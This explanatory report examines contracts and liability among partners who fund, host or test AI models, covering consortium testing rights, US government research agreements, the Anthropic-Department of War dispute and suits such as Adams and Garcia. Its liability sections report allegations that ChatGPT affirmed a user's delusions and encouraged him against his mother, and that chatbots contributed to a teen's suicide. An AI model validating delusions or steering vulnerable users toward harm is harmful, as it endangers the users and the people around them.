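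Companies have started to form similar groups. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which Mistral AI, Perplexity and other companies plan to help build open models. No membership agreement appears to be public, so an outsider can't tell whether a member that contributes only data has the right to test a model or delay its release.

### Whether open release solves the problem

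Supporters of open models can argue that publishing the weights makes most of these clauses unnecessary. The data partner then has the same copy as the developer, so it can run white-box tests without permission and doesn't have to trust anyone's report. Outside researchers can also look for faults, and no company can cut off the partners' access in a later dispute.

These are real advantages, particularly for a small partner that would never win them in negotiation. But the partner gets the weights only when everyone else does, so it cannot test whether the model can guide an attack before the release it might have wanted to stop.

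Partners with equal access to a model's file can still differ in their ability to test it. BLOOM takes up about 350 gigabytes at its normal precision, so a partner needs at least five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load it. BigScience published only part of BLOOM's training data, so a partner may also be unable to trace a fault to its source.

A consortium can keep most of the benefits of openness by giving members the weights before releasing them to the public. DESCA's 45-day notice period would be a convenient time to do this. The 30 days for objections include about 21 business days, just enough for the 20 days of testing in the minimum testing clause. The template would still need the public-danger veto, because otherwise a member that found a serious problem on day 20 would have no valid ground to object.

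Early copies make a leak more likely, especially in a consortium of 20. Members that consider this too risky can instead give one copy to a tester chosen by the partners without access, and split the computing bill.

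## Models built by governments and companies together

When a government works with a single company, there is usually no assembly where partners vote, so safety depends largely on their contract. Either side may lack access. If the company keeps the weights, the government can't inspect the model, even if it supplied money, data or computing power. The company can't see how officials use the model if the government runs it on a closed network.

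### The standard research agreement

US companies often work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories under a *cooperative research and development agreement*, or CRADA. The company and the laboratory's operator share the research, and the government covers the laboratory's part of the cost. GAIN, a programme that supports nuclear energy companies, has a template for these agreements, the *Stevenson-Wydler (15 USC 3710a) Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2014).

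Each side can keep the rights to its own inventions, and the government gets a permanent free licence to use them. The government also gets unlimited rights in information that the project produces, unless a partner marks it as protected. The template doesn't mention model weights. If they count as information, the company can keep them confidential for five years by marking them. If it doesn't mark them, a laboratory with a copy could share them.

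The laboratory has only a weak claim to that copy. Under one clause, the department may request technical information from the project that is useful to the government or the public, until two years after the final report. Model weights might qualify, but the clause is mainly about archiving research, and a company would probably resist handing over its main product. The clause doesn't cover a model that the company trained at its own expense before the project.

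The Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016), last changed in October 2024, includes a department-wide template in which the parties agree not to create computer software. Partners in an AI project have to amend that sentence and should specify whether weights are software or data. Under GAIN's template, whoever writes software must deliver the source code and enough documentation for a competent user.

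Both templates give each side 30 days to object before the other publishes, but the publisher only has to consider the objection. A laboratory that found a danger could object to a paper about the model but couldn't block the paper or the sale of the model.

No party guarantees that the results are fit for any purpose or is liable for indirect losses. But the company indemnifies the government and the laboratory for their costs if a product based on the work injures someone or damages property. The company must receive prompt notice of the claim and a chance to control the defence.

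This indemnity covers only products that the company or its licensees make, use or sell. If the laboratory ran the model itself and caused an accident, the indemnity probably wouldn't protect the laboratory. It also excludes liability that results from the government's or the laboratory's negligence. This exclusion could discourage testing, because staff who find a danger and mishandle it are easier to blame than staff who never looked, and the government may lose its protection as a result. The partners can reduce this problem by agreeing that testing in good faith does not by itself weaken the indemnity.

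### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists the organisations that have signed memorandums of understanding. According to FedScoop, they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Such memorandums usually create few enforceable duties. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), posted in July, is better evidence of what a funded company must do, although signed versions may differ.

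| Subject | CRADA templates | Genesis sample contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of weights | Not mentioned | For a model adapted from an existing one: the partner that trained it, both partners, or the company, with the laboratory owning the architecture and training code |
| Safety tests before release | None required | Required for models that could enable serious harm, if the partners include the data use agreement |
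| Incident notices | None specific to the model | Injuries, damage and likely media attention "as soon as possible"; security incidents "promptly" |
| Stopping the project | Either side, after an agreed notice period | Either side, after 30 days; the department can also stop it at a six-month review or over a missed milestone |
| Company's indemnity | Injury and property damage from its products | Any claim resulting from the project, except where the government is at fault |

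The company signs a funding agreement with the department and a separate project agreement with its partners. Most of the safety terms are in an optional part of the project agreement, the *data use agreement* between the company and a national laboratory. A team without a laboratory partner could therefore receive federal money without accepting those terms. Even if a team accepts them, violating them may not breach the funding agreement. The department should repeat the most important terms in the funding agreement.

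The best of these terms applies to models that could help someone design a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or exploit critical infrastructure. Before such a model leaves the project, the partners must test it by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and carry out a safety assessment. The model in the invented example would clearly qualify. But the sample doesn't specify who chooses the testers, how long they have or what result would prevent a release. The partners "may" withhold a high-risk model. If they release it, they must add restrictions and safeguards that match the risk, and they apparently decide for themselves what matches.

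The government has a stronger position on access than under a CRADA. Even when the company deploys the model, the department and the laboratory keep permanent licences to use and modify what the project produced. The company must also make the model available to scientists through the American Science Cloud, a government platform. However, a licence does not guarantee a copy of the model, and the platform could offer it only through an interface. The contract should therefore require delivery of the weights if the laboratory is meant to test them.

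The laboratory's position is weaker if the project adapts a model the company already had. The laboratory's licence to the older model covers only work on the project, and the company can revoke it. The laboratory must stop using the model when the project ends unless the two sides agree on a new licence.

The department can refuse payment for a deliverable that doesn't meet the agreed criteria. It has ten business days to decide, and must describe any fault and give the company a chance to correct it. The suggested criteria for a finished model include interpretability, control and resistance to attack, but this wording is in brackets, so the parties can remove it. Without it, a company could be entitled to payment for a model that works well but is dangerous. For the six-month review, the company writes a self-assessment on a form that covers goals, costs, delays and problems but has no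 section on safety tests.

The list of reportable incidents appears to come from contracts for physical research. It covers hospital treatment, breaches of environmental permits and more than $50,000 of damage to government equipment. A test result showing that the model can plan an attack would fit only loosely, as a problem that might prompt questions from the public or as an incident with "potential for high visibility in the media". The data use agreement requires partners to report security incidents promptly, which would include theft of the weights, but only if they had signed it.

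Another weakness is that the department's technical representative, the official most likely to understand a warning, can't order another month of tests. The company need not follow the representative's advice if it would change the project's cost or timetable. Changing the contract normally requires signatures from both sides, including the company that wants to launch.

### National models

Some governments fund a general model for their whole country or research community. The first such model in the US programme is Genesis-Science-1. The Department of Energy is developing it with the company Arcee and plans to publish it with open weights (Department of Energy, 2026). As in a research consortium, a laboratory that wants to object before publication needs an early copy and a right to delay the release.

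In 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build Korean models with state-supported computing and data, and planned to eliminate teams after regular evaluations. In January 2026 it dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had used a component from the Chinese Qwen models, which counted against it because the programme was meant to produce independent Korean technology. The ministry was willing to drop a large company for missing a condition, and a funder could treat a failed safety test the same way, provided it announces the standard before the competition starts.

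As with an EU grant, withdrawing the funding doesn't stop the company from releasing the model. It may even weaken the funder's position, since the company no longer has to meet the funder's conditions.

### Weights on a government network

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would place one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three national laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The contract does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory may inspect or retrain the weights, or whether it must report misuse to OpenAI.

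On a network like this, the developer loses most of the tools it uses to keep a model safe. It can't read the logs, block a user or switch the model off. If it finds a fault in another copy of the model, the laboratory's copy keeps the fault until someone with access to the network installs a corrected version. And if the model causes an incident, the developer may not find out, so the reporting deadlines in the state laws might never start.

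A limit on use is also hard to enforce because the developer can't see whether officials respect it. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) shows how much trouble such a limit can cause.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of War began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

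Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the later court opinion that is the source for these terms and most of the dates below. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the president's order.

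| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth tells the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out |
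| March 3 | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the determination |
| August | A federal judge in California rules that a parallel designation was unlawful |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the March 3 determination by two votes to one |
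| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The department denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits, not about any planned operation. The department wanted the law to be the only limit, and Anthropic was unwilling to rely on the law alone. The law can change, or officials can reinterpret it, and an "all lawful uses" term would then permit new uses without the developer's agreement.

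The department also had a security argument. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

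Anthropic argues that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's further complaint that the secretary did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The complaint has some merit if the danger was that Anthropic might alter Claude, because a hearing could have covered technical ways to prevent that.

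The California case concerned a different statute and a wider ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes orders that barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The court called the government's record "slim". Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the court found the designation was "unlawful retaliation". The two rulings are therefore compatible, and the department can keep removing Claude from its own systems.

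Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. But the 180 days ended on September 2, before the appeals court had ruled, so a developer can lose the customer even if it wins in court.

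Better terms might have reduced both sides' access problems. The department feared changes to the model that it couldn't detect. It could have run a fixed version, checked by its fingerprint, and accepted updates only after its own tests. That version could still have contained behaviour that Anthropic had trained into it earlier, so the department would have had to test for that too. Anthropic feared uses of the model that it might not be able to see. An inspector with security clearance, acceptable to both sides, could have examined the logs and reported only whether officials had broken an agreed limit. Neither measure would have settled whether a company may set such limits.

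### Testing agreements with government institutes

Some government bodies test models they neither fund nor buy. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does this testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

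The centre has better access to models than most co-funders. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the centre tests models before and after release, and that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement doesn't mention access to weights or training data, so testers may be unable to examine a model's internal workings.

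In Britain, Microsoft agreed to work with the AI Security Institute on testing high-risk abilities and the safeguards against them. They will also study how models behave with users in sensitive situations. McCann (2026), in *The New Standard*, reports that Google and xAI will work with the institute too, but describes only Microsoft's work in detail.

The full agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear how far they bind the companies. A company may have a firm duty to provide a model for testing and still be free to ignore the results. NIST writes that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the centre can recommend changes but not require them. Neither NIST's announcement nor McCann's account of the British work mentions a power for either institute to delay a release. Microsoft later called for a law requiring government tests, which suggests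 that these agreements do not have the force of such a law.

A bad test result can still have consequences, because the testers can report it to officials who have other powers. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models. But such interventions depend on politics as well as evidence, and a company can't predict them from the testing agreement.

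A public funder won't necessarily see an institute's findings. A federal agency might hear of them through the interagency group that works with CAISI, but a state university or foreign ministry probably would not. The funder can require the developer to let the institute share its findings with a named official.

### A checklist for public funders

Before the agency in the invented example signs, it should check that the contract covers these points:

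1. *Test access.* The contract includes the minimum testing clause and names the results that would delay a release. If a government institute also tests the model, the agency receives its findings.
2. *Incident notices.* The developer gives notice under the 24-hour clause drafted for all four partners, which covers dangerous test results as well as actual harm. If the agency runs a copy on a closed network, it owes the developer the same notice, with classified details removed.
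3. *Staged payments.* The agency pays its $150 million in four stages: $30 million at signing, $45 million when the data is ready, $45 million when the finished model passes its safety tests, and $30 million six months after release. If the tests reveal the danger to water utilities, the agency still holds $75 million. At the expected $1 million a day in sales, that equals about 75 days of revenue. It should persuade the developer to spend a month on a repair, but perhaps not half a year, so the agency also needs a right to block the release.
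4. *Later changes.* The developer announces updates in advance and can't alter a copy on a government network remotely. The agency tests each update before installing it. New kinds of use need both sides' written agreement, even if a change in the law has made them legal. If the two sides separate, the developer keeps supplying safety repairs until the agency has removed the model.
5. *A technical contact with security clearance.* The developer names an employee, and a deputy, who may enter the closed network to investigate a fault. The agency names an equally qualified official who can order up to 20 business days of extra tests without amending the contract. Clearances can take months, so both sides should apply for them well before the model is ready.

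## Who pays when the model causes harm

Partners can agree on how to divide the cost of harm, but their agreement doesn't bind the people who are harmed. Suppose someone uses the model in the invented example to attack a water utility, and the contaminated water makes hundreds of residents ill. The partners' contract may make the developer solely responsible for harm, but the residents never signed it, so they can still sue the cloud company, which has far more money. The clause matters only afterwards, when the cloud company asks the developer to reimburse what it paid.

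A developer's terms of use may limit what its customers can claim, but they don't normally limit claims by residents who never used the model.

### Five routes to a partner that did not build the model

The details vary between American states, but an injured person usually has to prove something like this:

| Route | What the injured person must prove | Who is exposed in the example |
|---|---|---|
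| Negligence | The partner owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the harm | The agency or cloud company, if it tested or approved the model |
| Defective product | The partner made or sold a product whose defect caused the harm; carelessness is usually unnecessary | The cloud company, if it sells the model |
| Supply of a component | The partner's part was defective, or the partner substantially helped to build it into a product that became defective as a result | The data partner, if its data was poisoned |
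| Aiding another's wrong | The partner knew of the wrong and gave substantial help | The cloud company, if it kept hosting a model it knew to be dangerous |
| Control of the company | The partner abused its control of the developer, or itself directed the harmful activity | A partner that runs the developer's business |

Funding alone rarely creates a duty to strangers, so a partner that only provides money is hard to sue for negligence. It is also hard to hold liable on the ground that it controls the developer. The US Supreme Court held in 1998 that a parent company is not liable for its subsidiary's pollution just because it owns the subsidiary, though it can be liable for its own part in running the plant. Most partners in an AI project own much less than a parent does. Redmond (2026), in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, describes Microsoft as OpenAI's parent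 company but puts its stake at 27%.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that American courts have typically viewed software as a service, which leaves it unclear whether strict product liability covers language models. If a model is a product, a partner that sells it can be liable even if it was careful, whereas if the model is a service, the injured person generally has to prove that the partner was careless.

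### The Adams suit

Stein-Erik Soelberg lived in Connecticut with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams. In August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, he killed her and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco on December 11, 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025), the complaint describes the case as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party.

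The bank's claims about what caused the deaths are still allegations. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* summarises the complaint, in which the bank claims that ChatGPT accepted Soelberg's delusions and encouraged him to see his mother as part of a conspiracy. The bank argues that the product had a design defect and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said that it would review the filings and that it was improving ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

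In its complaint, the bank accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release of GPT-4o "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (Fortune, 2025). The bank would have to prove both that Microsoft approved the model and that it knew about the shortened tests. Records from the two companies' joint safety board might settle both points if the board reviewed GPT-4o, but they are not public. The bank would also have to show that Microsoft owed Adams a duty and that proper testing would have prevented her death.

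Microsoft's defence is not public either. The company did not immediately respond to questions about the Adams suit, and it declined to comment on a similar one filed in March 2026. In that suit, Rita Chesterton of Pennsylvania alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards. Microsoft could argue that OpenAI designed and ran ChatGPT, that its own review created no duty to the public, and that it didn't cause the harm.

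No court appears to have ruled on whether Microsoft is liable. In February 2026 a judge ordered twelve suits to be coordinated, including the bank's, which the bank had opposed. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also paused arguments over the complaints' legal sufficiency until a new judge took charge of the group. That judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

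By December the group had grown to 33 suits. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the court has not yet decided whether it is. After a July hearing, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

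The complaint also lists 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors as defendants, and Chesterton's complaint lists ten unnamed investors. California lets plaintiffs sue people they can't yet identify and name them later, so a smaller funder may learn long after the filing that it is a defendant. An investor would still have strong defences if it had only supplied money.

### The suit for Soelberg's estate

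Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal suit in December 2025 against Altman and several OpenAI companies, but not Microsoft. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) notes that, by contrast, the suit by the victim's estate "also names Microsoft". The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* says the two cases have the same defendants, which is probably a mistake. The federal judge observed that the state case includes all the federal defendants, which would be true even if Microsoft were an additional defendant in the state case.

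On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the federal case in favour of the state one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. He reasoned that a risk of violence towards Adams might differ from a risk of self-harm, and that the defendants might have known about one and not the other, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. A partner could therefore win one case and lose the other, even though both concern the same model and conversations.

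### What happened to Google in the Garcia case

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went further on a technology partner's liability. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI. Google did not run the app, but the app's founders had developed chatbot technology at Google, and in August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed their company's technology.

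Garcia argued that Google had contributed so much money, staff and technology that it was in effect a co-creator of the app. She also alleged that Google had supplied a component and aided the company's wrongdoing. ClickOrlando (2025) reported that Google, its parent Alphabet and the two founders denied responsibility.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims against Google. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She allowed the component claim because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in building its models into the app. She allowed the aiding claim because Garcia alleged that Google knew of the danger and provided computing services that the app needed.

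At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling was not a finding that Google had done any of this. The allegations never went to trial, because in January 2026 Google, Character.AI and the founders agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. A settlement isn't an admission, and the ruling does not bind the California judges hearing the cases against Microsoft.

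Still, it gives a cloud company reason to worry. If the cloud company in the example learns that the model can guide an attack on a water utility and keeps the servers running, a plaintiff could argue that ordinary hosting was substantial help. A contractual right to suspend the service would let the company avoid this claim without risking a claim for breach of contract.

*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that if courts classify a chatbot as a product, it falls under a well-developed body of law that some people consider "highly punitive". States, as well as injured people, may use such law. Florida has brought the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026). An agreement among partners would not bind a state or a victim.

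### What changes in Europe after December 9, 2026

EU legislation has settled much of the argument about products and services. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. Older products generally remain under the 1985 rules.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. The directive does not treat information itself as a product, so a defendant may still argue that a claim is really about the information in an AI system's answer.

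Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The residents in the example could claim for their illness. The water utility could not claim the cost of repairing its pumps, though it might sue under other national laws.

Several partners can be liable for the same model. The company that develops it counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that has a product made and sells it under its own name. If the developer is outside the EU, a European partner that imports the product can be liable in its place or alongside it. For example, if a partner agency launches an American developer's model in Europe as its own chatbot, an injured user may have a claim against both.

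The maker of a defective component can be liable too, if the manufacturer of the finished product authorised its use. The component may be intangible, and it may be a digital service that the product needs to work. A model inside a medical app would probably qualify, but courts will have to decide whether the data partner's records or the cloud company's hosting would.

A partner that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is treated as its manufacturer. The test is how the change affects the product and its risks, so a change that uses far less compute than the AI Act's one-third threshold can still make a partner liable. The original developer can't rely on the model having been safe at launch if a later update under its control made the model defective.

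The directive also gives injured people a better chance of seeing the evidence. Adams's estate says OpenAI refused to hand over the full history of her son's chats. Under the directive, a person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to disprove this. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

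A partner without access can't disclose logs it does not hold, but it may need those logs to rebut a presumption. The agency's contract should therefore require the developer and the cloud company to preserve evidence after an incident and supply it for the agency's defence, even after the partnership ends.

When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them *jointly and severally liable*, which means the injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of them. No contract can limit this right. The business that pays can then seek repayment from the others under national law, and they may agree how much each will owe. Under the directive, an agreement not to seek repayment from a very small software supplier whose component was defective is binding. The data partner might qualify if it supplied software, but a developer with $300 million in annual revenue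 is much too large.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university consortium that publishes a model for anyone to use could qualify if courts treat the weights as software. If a company then builds the model into a paid product, the company can be liable for the model's defects, but the consortium is not. The consortium could lose the exemption if it charged for the model, or if it asked for users' personal data in return and used it for more than improving security or compatibility. Even if exempt, it could face a negligence claim under national law.

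### A $100 million judgment

Suppose the residents win $100 million in California. The court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the developer, 20% to the cloud company and 10% to the agency, based on what each partner did rather than how much money it put in. The cloud company's share is therefore $20 million.

The residents collect the whole $100 million from the cloud company because it can pay quickly. It then asks the other two for $80 million. The agency repays its $10 million. The developer owes $70 million, but the partners' contract caps its repayment at $25 million. The cloud company ends up with this bill:

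$100 million − $25 million − $10 million = $65 million

That is more than three times its share. The cap has shifted $45 million of the cost from the developer to the cloud company without changing what the residents receive.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- All three partners are liable to the residents for the entire loss.
- The agency has no public immunity. California's public bodies are generally liable only where a statute allows it, and federal agencies have their own protections. If the agency paid nothing, the cloud company would bear $75 million.
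- The cap is valid and covers repayments for outsiders' claims. California does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or deliberate harm.
- The developer can pay $25 million, and nobody has insurance.
- The residents' losses are economic, such as medical bills and lost wages.

The last assumption matters because California limits joint liability. In ordinary negligence cases, each defendant can be made to pay all of the economic losses, but only its own portion of losses such as pain and grief. If $60 million of the judgment were for pain and grief, the developer would pay the residents $42 million of that, the cloud company $12 million and the agency $6 million. The residents could collect the remaining $40 million from the cloud company, which would recover $25 million from the developer and $4 million from the agency. The cloud company would bear $23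 million in all, only $3 million more than its share.

This limit may not help in a product case, because California courts have held businesses that supply the same defective product jointly liable for all the harm. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect both whether defendants lose and how they split a judgment.

A settlement can change who pays. If the developer settled with the residents for $15 million and a California judge found that the settlement was made in good faith, the cloud company would generally lose its right to make the developer pay a share based on fault. It would keep any right to repayment expressly promised in the contract, which is a good reason to include such a promise.

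### Whether a safety review increases exposure

A cautious partner's lawyer might advise it to stay out of safety reviews. The main allegation against Microsoft in the Adams suit is that it approved the model. Redmond also notes Microsoft's place on the joint safety board when describing the Chesterton suit. If Microsoft had not helped review models, the plaintiffs would have had one less argument.

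Under the doctrine of *negligent undertaking*, someone who takes on work to protect other people and does it carelessly can be liable if the carelessness increases the danger, if another party had a duty to those people to do the work, or if someone relied on the work. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses this theory and alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. A plaintiff could use the same theory against a partner that had promised to check the tests.

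Reviewing a product's safety doesn't make a partner responsible for everything about it. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which partly owned the manufacturer, Dow Corning, and had researched the safety of silicone for it. The California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical owed the women no duty, because its limited research did not amount to taking on responsibility for the implants' safety. A partner that agrees only to test for cyberattacks, and records that limit, could use this reasoning if the model harms someone in another way, though this would be harder if the partner had signed a statement calling the model "safe for release".

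Ignorance protects a partner against only some claims. It is a defence to a claim of aiding another's wrong, because the plaintiff must prove that the partner knew about the wrong. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that a federal judge sent the question of Microsoft's "actual knowledge" to trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission. That case concerned money given to a charity, not an unsafe product, but it shows that a partner's liability can depend on what its executives knew.

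Under negligence law, liability also depends on what a reasonable company would have found out. Judge Seeborg wrote that a failure-to-warn claim depends on "actual or constructive" knowledge. Constructive knowledge means what a company should have known. A jury would probably have little sympathy for a cloud company that ignored obvious warnings in its own logs. If the company sold the model as a product, it might be strictly liable even if it had no warning.

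A review can also prevent the accident. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 4% without a review and 2% with one. If an accident happens, the cloud company has a 40% chance of losing in court without a review and a 60% chance with one. The review then lowers its overall chance of losing a lawsuit from 1.6% to 1.2%. With these invented court odds, a review lowers that overall chance if it prevents more than a third of accidents.

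That benefit shrinks if the partner can't stop a release. A partner without a veto should at least be able to suspend its own hosting or use of the model, and should record any objection in writing.

### Indemnities, insurance and caps

An *indemnity* is a promise by one party to cover another's losses from specified claims. For example, the developer might promise to cover every claim by an injured outsider. Insurance transfers some of the loss to a company outside the project, and a cap limits what one partner owes another. The table shows how each would apply to the $100 million judgment, assuming the same shares of fault and only economic losses.

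| Arrangement | Developer bears | Cloud company bears | Agency bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or indemnity | $70m | $20m | $10m | $0 |
| $25m cap on the developer's repayment | $25m | $65m | $10m | $0 |
| Full indemnity from a developer that can pay | $100m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full indemnity from a developer with only $30m | $30m | $60m | $10m | $0 |
| $25m cap and a $50m policy covering all three | $25m | $20m | $5m | $50m |

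The main weakness of an indemnity is that the developer may be unable to pay. In the fourth row, the developer promised to cover everything, but the cloud company is almost as badly off as it was under the cap. An accident serious enough to produce a large judgment may also drive away the developer's customers, leaving it with less money to pay. A partner relying on an indemnity should ask for security, such as a bank guarantee or money in a separate account.

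An indemnity's wording can also leave a partner exposed. Technology companies often indemnify customers against copyright claims, but that doesn't cover a partner facing a claim for injury. Courts may also read a general indemnity as excluding losses caused by the recipient's own negligence, an exclusion that the government indemnity for laboratory research states expressly. A partner accused of reviewing a model carelessly would then lose its protection in the kind of case it feared most. The clause should state whether it covers good-faith safety reviews and who pays the legal costs until fault is established.

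A public agency may be unable to indemnify the cloud company in return. US federal agencies generally can't promise to cover an unlimited future loss without specific authority from Congress, so the company should not count on an open-ended indemnity from a federal partner, even if an official has signed one.

Insurance gives better protection against a partner's bankruptcy, but only if the policy covers the accident. Insurers have begun to exclude some AI claims from general policies, so the partners need to check that theirs covers injuries caused by the model's answers and actions. The policy should name every partner as an insured party and let each one report a claim, because a partner without access may learn of an incident too late to meet the deadline. Even then, the policy probably won't cover everything a plaintiff asks for. The Adams estate, for example, is seeking punitive damages,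 which a company generally can't insure against in California.

Caps are most useful to small partners. The data partner contributed $50 million in data, and a judgment several times that size could bankrupt it. A cap equal to its contribution would let it join the project, though the others would bear some of the cost if its data caused the harm. The developer has a weaker case for a low cap because it holds the weights and can do the most to prevent an accident. If the partners exempted outsiders' claims from the developer's $25 million cap, the cloud company's share of the judgment would fall from $65 million back to $20 million, as long as the developer could pay.
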